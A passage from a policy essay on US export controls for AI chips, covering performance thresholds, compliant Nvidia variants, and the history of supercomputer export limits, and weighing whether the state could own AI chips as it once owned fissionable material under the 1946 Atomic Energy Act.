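Companies objected to the controls from the start. Commenters on the 2022 rule warned that foreign companies, including Chinese ones, would replace American suppliers, and that manufacturers abroad would remove American technology from their products to escape US jurisdiction. BIS replied that it had tried to keep the controls as focused as possible, but it declined to narrow the provisions that cover foreign-made goods.

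Nvidia makes a similar argument about its variants. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure in May 2025 and said they had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Nvidia has a financial interest in selling to China, but compliant variants may still benefit the United States by keeping Chinese developers on American hardware and software. Policymakers have to judge whether that benefit is worth the added computing power, because they can't settle the question by defining a chip.

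Other commenters wanted BIS to consult the industry before imposing rules and to give companies longer to adapt. BIS answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have allowed Chinese buyers to stockpile equipment. Companies need notice to comply properly, but notice also gives them time to sell existing products and design new ones. This problem is hard to avoid with a definition based on numbers.

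A different group of companies has objected to the factory presumption. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorized because of where they are headquartered, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. The law firm also describes a significant new compliance burden throughout the supply chain. Designers, as well as foundries, have to supply information and apply for approval. BIS argued in 2025 that the burden would be small because few foundries can make these chips, but there are many more designers.

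### Did the 2023 definition hold?

The 2022 definition quickly failed to limit large-scale training because the A800 and H800 kept all the arithmetic performance that training needs. The 2023 version has a more mixed record, so the 2022 failure may not mean that every numerical definition of a chip will fail once a maker starts designing around it.

Aarne and Petrie argue that technical thresholds are always imperfect but can still work. Their report is about computing hardware that could let its owner prove to other countries how it was being used. An agreement on such hardware would need to define the relevant chips. They offer the US rules as a proof of concept. In their view, the 2023 revision appears to have covered the relevant chips, so that smuggling replaced legal circumvention.

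There is good evidence of chip smuggling. The US Justice Department alleged in December 2025 that one network had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. For most of that period, the H20 could be sold without an export licence. Buyers would have had little reason to break the law for H100s if the H20 had suited their purposes just as well.

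Legal circumvention continued, however. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in a single quarter before the licence requirement took effect in April 2025. Aarne and Petrie's report, published that month, omits the H20, which was then the most important compliant variant.

Gupta, Walker and Reddie reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), where they called hardware-centred export controls futile. They argued that Chinese companies were using restricted chips and also getting more out of unrestricted ones through better software. Their main example was Tencent, which used H20s to power its large language model Hunyuan-Large. The paper is partly out of date because it describes the period when Nvidia could sell the H20 freely, but it remains good evidence that the 2023 thresholds let through a chip that was useful to a leading AI company.

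That evidence does not show that the controls were futile, because a company that can build a good model with weaker chips might build a better one, or build it sooner, with stronger chips. The 85% cut in arithmetic performance hampered training much more than the H800's slower links had. The 2023 definition hindered large-scale training on lawfully exported chips reasonably well, but it was a poor limit on running models.

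This gap matters more now because developers increasingly train models by having them produce many attempted solutions and rewarding the good ones. Producing those attempts is the same kind of work as answering users, so a chip with fast memory can do part of the training too. BIS could narrow the gap by writing memory limits into 3A090, as it apparently did in the April letters. Each added limit leaves chipmakers fewer easy ways to design around the rule, but it also covers more ordinary products. For example, the limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second was low enough to affect a gaming card.

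### The contrast with uranium

Uranium law has something like a compliant variant at the boundaries between its categories. Reactor designers favour fuel enriched to 19.75%, which in relative terms is 1.25% below the 20% line, about as close as the H20 is to the 2,400 threshold. They get most of the benefits of more highly enriched fuel and avoid the strictest security rules. Specialists argue about this fuel for much the same reason they argue about the H20, since it may still be useful for what the stricter rules were meant to prevent.

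Uranium fuel enriched to 19.75% is still special nuclear material. To take it out of that class, its owner has to dilute it to the natural share of uranium-235, which makes it no better for a bomb than mined uranium. A chip, however, can fall outside 3A090 altogether and still serve a few dozen users as quickly as an H100.

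## How a fixed performance threshold ages

A performance threshold goes out of date even if no company designs around it. New chips are faster than old ones, so a fixed threshold covers a larger share of each generation, and better software lets a chip with a given score do more. Between 1992 and 2006, the United States controlled exports of whole computers by calculated speed and repeatedly had to raise the limit.

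### Supercomputer controls, 1992 to 2006

Officials scored computers by composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Like TPP, the score gave more weight to operations on longer numbers, but the difference was smaller. A 16-bit operation counted half as much as a 64-bit one, compared with a quarter as much under TPP.

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress, gives the speeds above which exporters needed a licence. From 1996 the limit depended on the destination, and the later figures here are for a group of about fifty countries that included China, Russia and India.

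| Year | Limit (MTOPS) | Buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | All |
| 1994 | 1,500 | All |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian (2,000 for military) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian (6,500 for military) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | All |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | All |

The limit rose 974-fold in ten years, an average of almost exactly one doubling a year, but the increases came in bursts. It stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years, and then two presidents announced five increases in thirty months.

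The best-known embarrassment came in 1999, when Apple's new desktop, the Power Mac G4, exceeded 2,000 MTOPS. A 1997 statute required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above that threshold to the same fifty or so countries. Apple made a television advertisement in which tanks surround the machine. President Clinton had already announced in July that the threshold would rise to 6,500 MTOPS, but the statute required a six-month wait before the increase took effect.

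The statute also required officials to inspect exported machines above the limit. In January 2002 a Commerce Department official testified that about 700 inspections had yet to be done, some of them for computers that were no longer advanced enough to need a licence.

### What the critics found

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, called the system ineffective. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), people had already linked ordinary computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. Officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told GAO that the skills to build a cluster were available worldwide, including in China and India, although running one was harder.

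GAO also criticized the MTOPS measure itself, which depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and left out the time it took to fetch data from memory and the quality of the connections between processors. Experts whom the Defense Department brought together in 1997 found that real performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two.

The auditors' third complaint was about how the government chose the number. It had set the limit at 28,000 because manufacturers expected an eight-processor machine rated at 26,000 to be widely available by early 2001. That limit lasted less than five months. The 190,000 limit reportedly came from a product too, a server with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors. (BIS seems to have done much the same in 2026 with the MI325X.)

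*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart 1995) had proposed a more principled method. The government-commissioned study starts from three conditions for any such control: some important military problems must require fast computers, hostile countries must be able to pursue those problems, and the computers must have features that make control possible. These conditions give a range for the limit.

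- The lower bound is the speed of machines that no government can realistically control, because manufacturers sell too many of them through too many channels. They put it at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995.
- The upper bound is the speed at which important military uses begin. They found a group of research uses starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and a group of operational uses, such as defence against anti-ship missiles, at about 10,000.

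The forecasters expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000. On those figures, uncontrollable machines would exceed the performance needed for the first group of military uses within about two years and for the second before the end of the decade. The forecasters recommended a review at least once a year. The government adopted a limit of 7,000 in January 1996 and left it there until July 1999, so poor forecasting was not the reason the limit became obsolete.

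A follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), found the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". By January 2001 Clinton wanted to end them because he thought there was no meaningful standard to base them on. In 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the underlying law.

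### A new measure with the same problem

Some experts told GAO that the government should count processors instead of calculating speeds. A limit of eight processors, for example, would need no revision as processors improved. But engineers could not agree on what counts as one processor, and the limit would have become looser every year as the computing power of eight processors grew.

The countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods, agreed on a different replacement in December 2005. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) brought it into US rules the following April. The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits and is expressed in weighted teraflops, or trillions of operations per second.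 Computers kept getting faster, and in December 2009 the same countries agreed to raise the limit on the new scale, according to a US rule quoted in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

A fixed limit can become too loose as well as too strict if engineers start to improve something the formula ignores, as has happened with the 2006 measure. Del Sozzo and colleagues show that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's leading data-centre chips peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has since fallen, because AI work does not need such long numbers.

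### How fast AI chips improve

Del Sozzo and colleagues measured the growth of Nvidia's data-centre chips. They collected the peak rated speeds of 102 models released between 2007 and 2025, mostly from Nvidia's own documents, and fitted an exponential curve:

speed = a × e^(bt)

where t is the year. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line with slope b, which ordinary regression can estimate. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by b. For 16-bit arithmetic, b is about 0.484, so speed doubles every 0.693 / 0.484 = 1.43 years.

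The result depends on which chips go into the sample. Epoch AI, a research group, covered 170 devices from many makers, analysed tensor cores separately from ordinary processing units, and found much slower growth.

| What was growing | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, best Nvidia chip each year | 68.7% | 1.32 | 13.7 times |
| 16-bit speed, all Nvidia data-centre chips | 62.3% | 1.43 | 11.3 times |
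| 16-bit speed, Epoch AI's wider sample | 36% | About 2.3 | 4.7 times |
| Memory bandwidth, all Nvidia data-centre chips | 22.6% | 3.41 | 2.8 times |

For export rules, the Nvidia series is probably the better guide, because buyers of AI chips mostly want Nvidia's products. But its growth was uneven. Nvidia added 16-bit hardware in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017, which together raised 16-bit speed about tenfold. Projecting the average growth rate forward assumes that engineers will find comparable improvements again.

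BIS adopted its threshold of 4,800 in October 2022. If a typical new data-centre chip becomes 11.3 times as fast in five years, then by October 2027 the threshold will be as low, relative to new chips, as a threshold of about 425 would have been in 2022:

4,800 / 11.3 ≈ 425

At Epoch AI's slower rate, the equivalent is about 1,030. Both figures are well below the 2,000 scored by Nvidia's V100, which was already five years old when the rule came out.

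This calculation assumes that TPP and 16-bit speed grow together. They usually do, but in 2016 new 16-bit hardware raised the speed without raising TPP, and the two have diverged again with the newest chips.

Nvidia's data-centre chips already show the drift. None released before 2019 meets either the 2022 conditions or the later, stricter ones, but most released since 2020 do.

### The gap between the best chip and the best exportable one

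A fixed limit also leaves the buyers it applies to further behind each year. Del Sozzo and colleagues measured this by dividing the TPP of the best chip on sale in the United States by that of the best chip Nvidia could export to restricted countries. For the US chip, they used the B300, which they rate at 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, the per-chip figure for an eight-chip server. That gives a TPP of 56,000, slightly below the 60,000 implied by Nvidia's highest figure.

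| Best exportable chip | TPP | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 23.6 times |
| H200, after the approval of December 2025 | 15,824 | 3.54 times |

Approving the H200 closed most of the gap at once, returning it to exactly what it would have been under the original 2022 rule. That rule let Nvidia export the H800, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H200. Measured by TPP per dollar, the gap fell from 5.16 times to 2.57 times.

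The relaxation narrows the gap only temporarily, however. If the H200 remained the best exportable chip while Nvidia's best chips improved by 68.7% a year, the gap would return to 23.6 times in about three years and eight months.

These figures assume that no other supplier fills the gap. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the H200 as only marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C, though they put Huawei's production at about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025. They doubt that any such lead will last, and cite Britain's failure to keep its textile machinery from spreading during the industrial revolution. That precedent is suggestive, but a mechanic could build a loom from memory, which nobody can do with a leading chip factory.

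### Shorter numbers

Much of the B300's high TPP comes from 4-bit arithmetic. If BIS counted only operations of 8 bits or more, the chip's score would be 36,000 instead of 56,000.

Four bits can represent only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits, and training usually needs more than 4-bit precision at least some of the time. The B300's TPP is 11.2 times that of the A100, which came out five years earlier, but its 16-bit speed is only about 7.2 times as high. A rule based on TPP therefore overstates the improvement for a developer who trains in 16 bits. If Nvidia left out the 4-bit circuits, the B300's TPP would fall by more than a third without affecting that developer.

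The drift caused by shorter number formats should end. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that numbers can keep getting shorter, and a 4-bit number can be halved only twice before it is a single bit. The slow growth of memory bandwidth is likely to matter for longer. Over five years arithmetic speed grows about four times as much as bandwidth, so a future chip will probably have less bandwidth than a chip with the same TPP has today. It will therefore be worse at answering a single user, a difference that TPP does not measure.

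### More efficient algorithms

Better training methods make every existing chip more useful, including those below the threshold. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months) between 2012 and 2023. Hernandez and Brown, at OpenAI, had earlier found a halving time of 16 months for image recognition between 2012 and 2019.

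These rates look similar until one projects them forward.

| Halving time | Reduction in computing needed over five years |
|---|---|
| 5 months | About 4,100 times |
| 8 months | About 180 times |
| 14 months | About 20 times |
| 16 months | About 13 times |

Even the slowest of these is slightly faster than the growth of Nvidia's chips. The range is too wide to use for calculating a threshold.

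In 2025, Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations of that period on small models and could explain a gain of less than a hundredfold, although earlier work implied about 22,000-fold over the eleven years. Most of the difference came from the transformer, the design behind modern language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with the amount of computing used. If they are right, better algorithms help a company with a huge data centre much more than one with a few hundred chips, and export controls would lose their effect more slowly than the headline estimates suggest.

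### Training across many sites

Data centres linked for distributed training are a modern equivalent of the clusters that GAO worried about. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect distributed training to let many data centres act as one, so sites with about 5,000 chips each might together carry out a training run that none could manage alone.

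Distance is a problem because chips that train a model together normally exchange results after every step. Suppose two sites train a model with 10 billion 16-bit parameters, or 20 gigabytes, over a connection of 1 gigabit per second. Sending all the parameters takes 160 seconds. If each step takes 10 seconds of calculation and the sites exchange results after each one, the job takes 17 times as long as it would without the delay. If each site works alone for 500 steps between exchanges, the delay adds only about 3%.

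The two copies of the model may drift apart in the meantime. With Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, published in 2023, eight groups of chips exchanged data 500 times less often than in ordinary training and produced a model of equal quality. The experiment used small models, so it is weak evidence about the largest ones. The same approach could also help a developer combine chips with slow links, or weaker chips that fall outside the definition, though each chip would still need enough memory for its part of the work.

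Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could respond by limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 might have fast internal links and an external link just fast enough to carry text to and from users. This would make it much harder for the group to join a larger training run, but the limit has to be lowered each time methods such as DiLoCo reduce the communication speed that training needs. They also conclude that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres.

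### Keep the number or raise it?

If a threshold stays fixed, it covers more and more ordinary products over time, but raising it lifts controls on machines that an earlier official thought dangerous.

The August 2000 increase let civilian buyers get computers of between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS without a licence. A government-sponsored study had identified 172 military applications run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, including 47 run on machines in that newly permitted range. GAO noted that the president's report to Congress mentioned only 22 applications and did not assess what their spread would mean for national security. However, an application run on a fast computer may also work on a slower one.

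Engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. By 2001, mass-produced Pentium chips offered about four times that, and a new desktop in 2004 had 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. The computing power needed to design an F-22 was still just as useful to a hostile air force, but governments could no longer withhold it. A limit of 958 MTOPS would therefore have obstructed trade without protecting anything.

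The 4,800 threshold already covers most new data-centre AI chips, but it does not yet cover ordinary desktops, and consumer products are improving more slowly. Nvidia's top gaming card of 2025, the RTX 5090, has a TPP only 27% higher than the RTX 4090 of 2022. At that pace, successors to the mid-range RTX 4070, which has a TPP of 1,864, would take about nine years to pass 4,800. This estimate rests on only two cards, and a new design could change the pace, but it suggests that ordinary desktops will take longer to reach BIS's threshold than the data-centre figures imply.

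### Revising the threshold on a schedule

Revising the threshold annually, as Goodman and colleagues recommended, would keep the drift small. At current rates, typical data-centre chips become 62% faster between yearly reviews, but 4.3 times as fast over three years.

A review date does not determine how reviewers set the limit, though. In 2000 the government reviewed the limit twice and both times based it on the computers available on the market. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the report justifying the increase to 190,000 also focused on the availability of such computers. Congress had tried to prevent this by requiring a written assessment of military uses before each increase. The president's staff produced thin assessments, and the compulsory delay before each increase left the limit out of date.

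Frequent rule-making does not guarantee that a threshold will be revised. BIS has amended its chip rules many times since 2022 without changing the 4,800 figure, while the trend in chip performance implies that typical chips became about seven times as fast. The obvious defence is that BIS wants the gap with China to widen. If so, keeping the threshold fixed is deliberate, but BIS would still do well to say when it expects the threshold to become impractical.

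### Indexing it to the best chips

A threshold could instead move automatically. One proposal that GAO collected would have required a licence for any computer fast enough to enter the Top 500, a public ranking of the world's most powerful machines. Another would have released a model from control once its maker had sold perhaps 100 or 500 of them in the United States. Critics of the second proposal objected that sales don't indicate a machine's importance to national security. That objection is strong for AI chips, since the most capable ones sell extremely well. The Top 500 proposal is harder to dismiss because the ranking uses a published test, but the ranking depends on owners reporting their machines.

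For chips, BIS could set the threshold at a fixed share of the best TPP on the market. In 2022 the figure of 4,800 was 30% of the H100's 15,824. The same share of the B300's 56,000 is about 17,000, so the H200 would have dropped below the main threshold without anyone deciding that it should. (BIS would also have had to relax its separate condition on performance density, which the H200 meets easily.)

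The H200's status would depend on which number formats BIS counted. If BIS ignored 4-bit arithmetic, the B300 would score 36,000 and the threshold would be about 10,900, which would keep the H200 in the class. An index therefore gives the leading chipmaker some influence over the rule, because Nvidia could raise the threshold for everything else it sells by adding a fast, rarely used format to its best product.

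A threshold indexed to the leading chips suits the United States if its aim is to stay a fixed distance ahead. It also spares exporters the uncertainty of waiting for the government to announce the next threshold. But it cannot keep a particular capability out of reach, because the permitted chips improve as fast as the leading ones.

### Tying it to a level of danger

Officials could also base the threshold on what they want to prevent. They would identify a harmful capability, estimate the computing needed to train a model that has it, and control chips accordingly. *Building on the Basics* sets its upper bound this way. An advantage is that there is a reason for the number.

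For AI, better algorithms reduce the computing needed. Suppose a threshold of 4,800 was right for a particular danger in 2022, and a hostile buyer can always assemble the same number of chips. If the computing needed halves every eight months, the threshold has to fall to about 27 after five years, which is below the score of a current smartphone processor. If it halves every 16 months, the threshold has to fall to about 360, close to the score of Nvidia's best data-centre chip of 2016.

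Goodman and colleagues treated their upper bound as roughly fixed while the lower bound rose towards it. With AI chips, the dangerous level of performance falls while ordinary products get faster, so the range of workable thresholds narrows from both ends. This example is crude, since dangerous models may depend on data and expertise as much as on computing. There is also no agreed way to measure how much computing a given danger requires.

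Some dangers may fade with time. A model that can find flaws in the software of 2022 is less of a threat once defenders have used better models to repair them, so an indexed threshold might be good enough for that kind of danger. Instructions for making a biological weapon, however, would probably still work years later. A threshold on individual chips could delay access to a model that gave such instructions, but officials would need another form of control by the time ordinary computers could train one.

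## Whether the state could own AI chips by definition

Ownership gives a state more control than licensing does. The US government once owned all fissionable material in the country under a 1946 law that also covered material not yet produced. An equivalent law for AI chips would need a definition such as export-control entry 3A090, whose thresholds chipmakers can design around and officials have to revise.

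### The title clause of 1946

*An Act for the development and control of atomic energy*, passed by the U.S. Congress in 1946, gave the Atomic Energy Commission "all right, title, and interest" in any fissionable material under US jurisdiction, "now or hereafter produced" (section 5(a)(2)). Ownership passed by operation of law, so no official had to find the material, seize it or sign for it. If a university made a few milligrams of plutonium, the Commission owned them as soon as they existed. The clause covered every "interest", so a bank that had lent money against some material lost its claim too.

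Congress promised just compensation to people who already owned an interest in fissionable material, to anyone who lawfully made some in privately financed research, and to people whose property the Commission later determined to be fissionable. Such a determination could therefore replace a company's ownership of an ordinary metal with a claim for its value.

The Commission could let people possess its material, sometimes for a charge, but possessing any without permission became a crime sixty days after the Act took effect. States and cities could not tax the material, because it was federal property.

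The clause was fairly easy to apply because hardly anyone outside the government could make the material. Congress prohibited private production except under contract in the Commission's own plants or in small research facilities, and contractors had to accept frequent inspections. The Commission usually knew what material existed because its own plants had made it.

In 1954 Congress transferred title to fissile material from the Commission to the United States and let private companies own licensed reactors. The government still owned the fuel and charged for its use. Any plutonium that formed in a company's reactor was government property from the start, and the government paid the company a "fair price" for producing it.

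### Why the government gave up ownership

The U.S. Congress ended mandatory government ownership with the *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964). In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, President Johnson (1964) called the old requirement "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry" and said the government would keep the control it needed.

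Congress did not change the definition of special nuclear material, but anyone who wanted to own some now needed a licence. The law, which appears in Udell's compilation, also let the Commission requisition or condemn material if it paid just compensation. The main practical change was that after 1964 the Commission had to pay private owners for material it withdrew, whereas it could recall its own property from users without buying it.

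The change took almost nine years. The Commission could lease fuel to power companies until the end of 1970 and had to end the remaining leases by 30 June 1973. It also guaranteed to buy plutonium from certain licensed reactors at set prices until the end of 1970. With the Commission's consent, companies could now pledge fuel as security for a loan.

The nuclear definition was therefore firm enough for the government to own all the material it covered, and it worked just as well for licensing once the government no longer wanted to own the material.

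### Public stakes in AI companies

A chip equivalent of the 1946 clause is hypothetical. No one appears to have seriously proposed in 2025 or 2026 that the US government take title to AI chips as a class, although several politicians and executives have suggested public ownership of other things.

The most ambitious proposal is Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. According to Fortune (2026), it would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in shares. The shares would go into a public fund with voting rights and board seats. The Trump administration has taken equity in more than a dozen companies and opened talks about a stake in OpenAI, according to the American Action Forum, a policy research group. Quartz lists Intel and nine quantum computing firms among the administration's holdings.

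Shareholders own part of a company, not its equipment. A public fund with half of OpenAI's stock could vote on how the company used its chips but could not recall them, and it would have no say over chips that OpenAI rented from someone else. These proposals also avoid having to define AI chips, because Congress can name three companies instead.

### The argument against automatic title

The case against a chip version of the 1946 clause can be set out in four premises.

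1. Automatic title requires a class whose members people can identify when they make them.
2. A chip must remain in the class for as long as the state is supposed to own it.
3. Nobody should be able to take a chip out of the class at will and still have the use of it.
4. A definition based on performance fails these conditions.

If all four are true, the state cannot own AI chips the way it owned plutonium. The first three are plausible, but each is stronger than it needs to be.

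### Identifying the chip when it is made

A die may not have a fixed performance score when it leaves the foundry, because the maker has yet to test it, disable faulty sections, set its clock speed and decide which product it will become. The same die design can end up in an H100, with a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,824, or apparently in an H20, with 2,368. If state ownership depended on TPP, the foundry could not tell from the bare die whether it belonged to the state.

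One reply is that title to a chip could pass to the state later, after the final test. Nuclear law never required perfect knowledge at the moment of production either. Plutonium forms gradually inside fuel rods, and nobody knows the exact amount until someone calculates or measures it, but under the 1954 Act the government owned all of it. The first premise should therefore require only that people can determine whether an item meets the definition before anyone sells, pledges or uses it.

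A performance definition passes this weaker test for most leading chips. An H100, for example, clearly exceeds a threshold of 4,800. But for a chip near the threshold, a 1% disagreement about peak speed would decide who owned it. Mistakes about ownership also affect more people than mistakes about licences. An exporter who misclassifies a chip may face a penalty, but someone who buys a chip that belonged to the government all along may lose it.

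Geography would also limit state ownership, however well the law defined AI chips. Congress limited the 1946 clause to material under US jurisdiction, which covered the government's plants in Tennessee and Washington State. TSMC makes most advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so the United States could take title to a chip only when it arrived in the country. Companies could avoid this by building their data centres elsewhere. In 1946 Congress also banned private imports and exports of fissionable material and barred people from taking part in its production abroad. A comparable ban on chips would cut American companies off from their main supplier.

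### Staying in the class

The second premise is weaker than it looks, because a law could fix title once, at the final test, and ignore whatever happened later. An ageing threshold may have to move, and a chip that was in the class one year could be outside it the next, but that would not affect title. Property usually works this way, as when a library still owns a book after changing its policy on which books to buy.

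Chips suit this rule better than uranium in one respect. Each chip is a separate object that can carry a serial number, so a register could record its owner for as long as the chip lasts. Uranium is a bulk material, and once two owners' batches are mixed, nobody can tell which atoms belonged to whom.

If title were fixed at the final test, a chip's specifications would no longer show who owned it. After a change in the threshold, the state could own one chip in a server and the company an identical one beside it, because the two had passed their final tests in different months. An inspector would need the register as well as the chip to tell who owned it. Altering a serial number could therefore hide a chip's ownership, whereas plutonium can still be identified as plutonium after it is relabeled.

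### Leaving the class at will

If the state's title to a chip is fixed, the holder also cannot end it by slowing the chip below the performance threshold.

The maker can still escape before title passes, by designing a compliant variant. Suppose the state owned every chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. A company that wanted the arithmetic speed of 100 H100s without using government property could buy 330 chips rated at 4,799:

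100 × 15,824 / 4,799 ≈ 330

A cluster of chips just below the threshold would need more power and more connections between chips, but it would be useful for many tasks. Nvidia makes lower-performance versions of its chips for customers in countries restricted by export rules, and sells its best chips elsewhere. If the state owned the chips above the threshold, American customers would want lower-performance versions too, and how much would depend on the government's terms. A cheap lease with few conditions might be acceptable, but a lease that let officials recall the chips at short notice would give every large buyer a reason to prefer chips just below the threshold.

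A uranium producer had no such choice. Uranium enriched to any useful degree was in the class.

### A list of named chips

The best reply to the fourth premise is to drop the performance formula. Congress could name the first models, such as the H100, H200 and B300, and let an agency add others by its own finding, as the Atomic Energy Commission could with fissionable materials. The legal description could refer to the die design as well as the product name, so that a maker could not avoid the law by renaming a chip.

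A list of named chips would be manageable. Del Sozzo and colleagues counted 102 Nvidia data-centre models released between 2007 and 2025, or between five and six a year. Everyone would know which chips were on the list, and slowing a chip down would not remove it. US officials have already come close to naming products by setting tariff ranges that closely match the specifications of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

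The weakness of a list is that a new chip stays outside it until the agency acts, and the maker could sell a great many in the meantime. After 1954, each addition by the Commission needed the President's written assent and thirty days of congressional session. Faster additions would suit chips better, but there is good reason for slow procedures when an agency could otherwise turn private property into public property overnight. The state could instead forbid the sale of any new data-centre processor until the agency has decided whether to list it. That would amount to pre-market approval, similar to the system for new medicines, and much of the control would then come from the approval rather than the ownership.

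The fourth premise is right about a bare performance formula but wrong about a list. A state could own AI chips as a class, but officials would have to keep deciding which chips the class included, whereas Congress could describe plutonium once, in 1946, without having to update the description.

### When the state owned machines

The 1946 Act also contains a precedent for state ownership of machines based on their performance, which is closer to the case of chips. The Act made the Commission the exclusive owner of facilities for producing fissionable material, except those that were useful for research and whose potential output, in the Commission's opinion, was too low to make enough for an atomic weapon "within a reasonable period of time".

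That test depended on a machine's theoretical capacity, much as TPP does, and officials decided how long a reasonable period was. Someone who improved a small research reactor might have caused it to meet the test. A state can therefore, in principle, own a class of machines defined by performance, and American law provided for such ownership for eight years.

Congress handled these machines a little differently from the material. It made private ownership unlawful, required a licence to manufacture or acquire them, and authorized the Commission to take existing ones for compensation, but it didn't repeat the phrase that vested title to the material "by virtue of this Act". It also gave up ownership of the machines before ownership of the material.

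| | From 1946 | From 1954 | From 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large production facilities | Government only | Private with a licence | Private with a licence |
| Fissionable or special nuclear material | Government only | Government only | Private with a licence |

The threshold for facilities had two advantages that a threshold for chips would lack. The amount of material needed for a bomb gave it a fairly stable reference point, and there were so few facilities that officials could judge each one individually. With millions of processors, they would have to judge by chip model. A production reactor is also a large building that cannot easily change hands.

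### Four hard cases

The cases below assume that the state owns every chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, without any list of named models.

A maker builds a chip with a performance of 6,000 but limits it to 4,500 with firmware, its built-in software. A customer buys the chip as private property, and two years later an update removes the limit. If the state owns every chip that currently performs above a threshold between those two figures, the customer loses the chip by installing the update, and a hacker who spread the update could make thousands of chips state property.

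This is plausible. In 2021 Nvidia sold a gaming card with a limit on cryptocurrency mining, then mistakenly released a driver that removed the limit for some users. Even without an update, an RTX 4090 D, which has a TPP of 4,708, would reach 4,800 if its owner ran it only 2% faster.

The law could instead count what the hardware is capable of, even if firmware limits it. Nuclear law similarly counts the plutonium in spent fuel before anyone has extracted it. But makers also disable parts of chips permanently, and a fair rule would have to exclude those parts. The rule would be workable, but officials would have to examine a chip's design, not just its data sheet, to learn which limits were reversible.

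A government that owned the chips might want to install its own firmware to check how lessees used them. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, expect companies to resist such monitoring on privacy grounds. They cite the 2016 dispute in which the FBI demanded Apple's help to open a suspect's iPhone, which ended without a ruling because the FBI found another way in. State ownership would weaken an objection to changing the hardware, since the state would be changing its own property. But the data and models on the chips would still belong to the user, so most of the privacy objection would remain.

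If officials cut the threshold for total processing performance (TPP) from 4,800 to 1,800, perhaps because better algorithms had made weaker chips dangerous, the class would include Nvidia's RTX 4070, a gaming card with a TPP of 1,864. The government would then own cards that people had already bought to play games at home.

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court applied this rule to movable goods. A federal price-support programme required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop in some years, and the Court held that this was a taking. It also rejected the argument that growers had accepted the condition by choosing to sell raisins. A government that took title to chips could hardly argue that their owners had accepted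 the risk by buying them.

If two million people owned the card and each card was worth $400, compensating them would cost the government $800 million. The government usually owes no such compensation when it tightens a licensing rule. When the US began requiring a licence for the H20 in 2025, Nvidia bore the $4.5 billion charge itself. Under an ownership regime, the agency that set the threshold would commit public money each time it lowered it, so it might leave a dangerous chip outside the class to save money.

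Congress anticipated this problem in 1946 when it promised compensation for materials the Commission added later. The Commission seems to have added few or none, so the promise cost the government little. An AI chip threshold tied to danger, by contrast, would have to fall repeatedly as algorithms improved.

The 1946 Act offers a milder model in its treatment of uranium ore from public land. The Commission owned certain ore that miners extracted there and could demand delivery once they had separated out the uranium. If it made no demand, its claim lapsed. It paid for the mining and processing, including a profit, but not for the value of the uranium in the ground. A chip law could similarly give the state an option to buy chips above a threshold. Gamers could then keep their cards unless the government chose to buy them.

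**A higher threshold.** If officials raised the threshold to 17,000 because newer chips had made 4,800 obsolete, the many H200s the state owned, which score 15,824, would no longer meet the definition. If title returned automatically to the former owners, someone who received $30,000 when the state took a chip would keep the money and get back a chip perhaps still worth $10,000. If the state kept its H200s, it would own chips it no longer considered worth controlling, while anyone could buy a new H200 privately.

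The state could instead sell the chips at the market price, as governments do with other surplus equipment. The 1964 law offers some guidance, because Congress had to specify what happened to the government's title. The law ended only title that the government held solely through the automatic clause, so material it had acquired in another way remained its property.

The nearly nine years between the 1964 law and the end of the fuel leases would be too long a transition for chips. If typical data-centre chips keep improving by 62% a year, new ones will be about 70 times as fast by the end of such a period. The state would have to sell its chips within a few years to get much for them.

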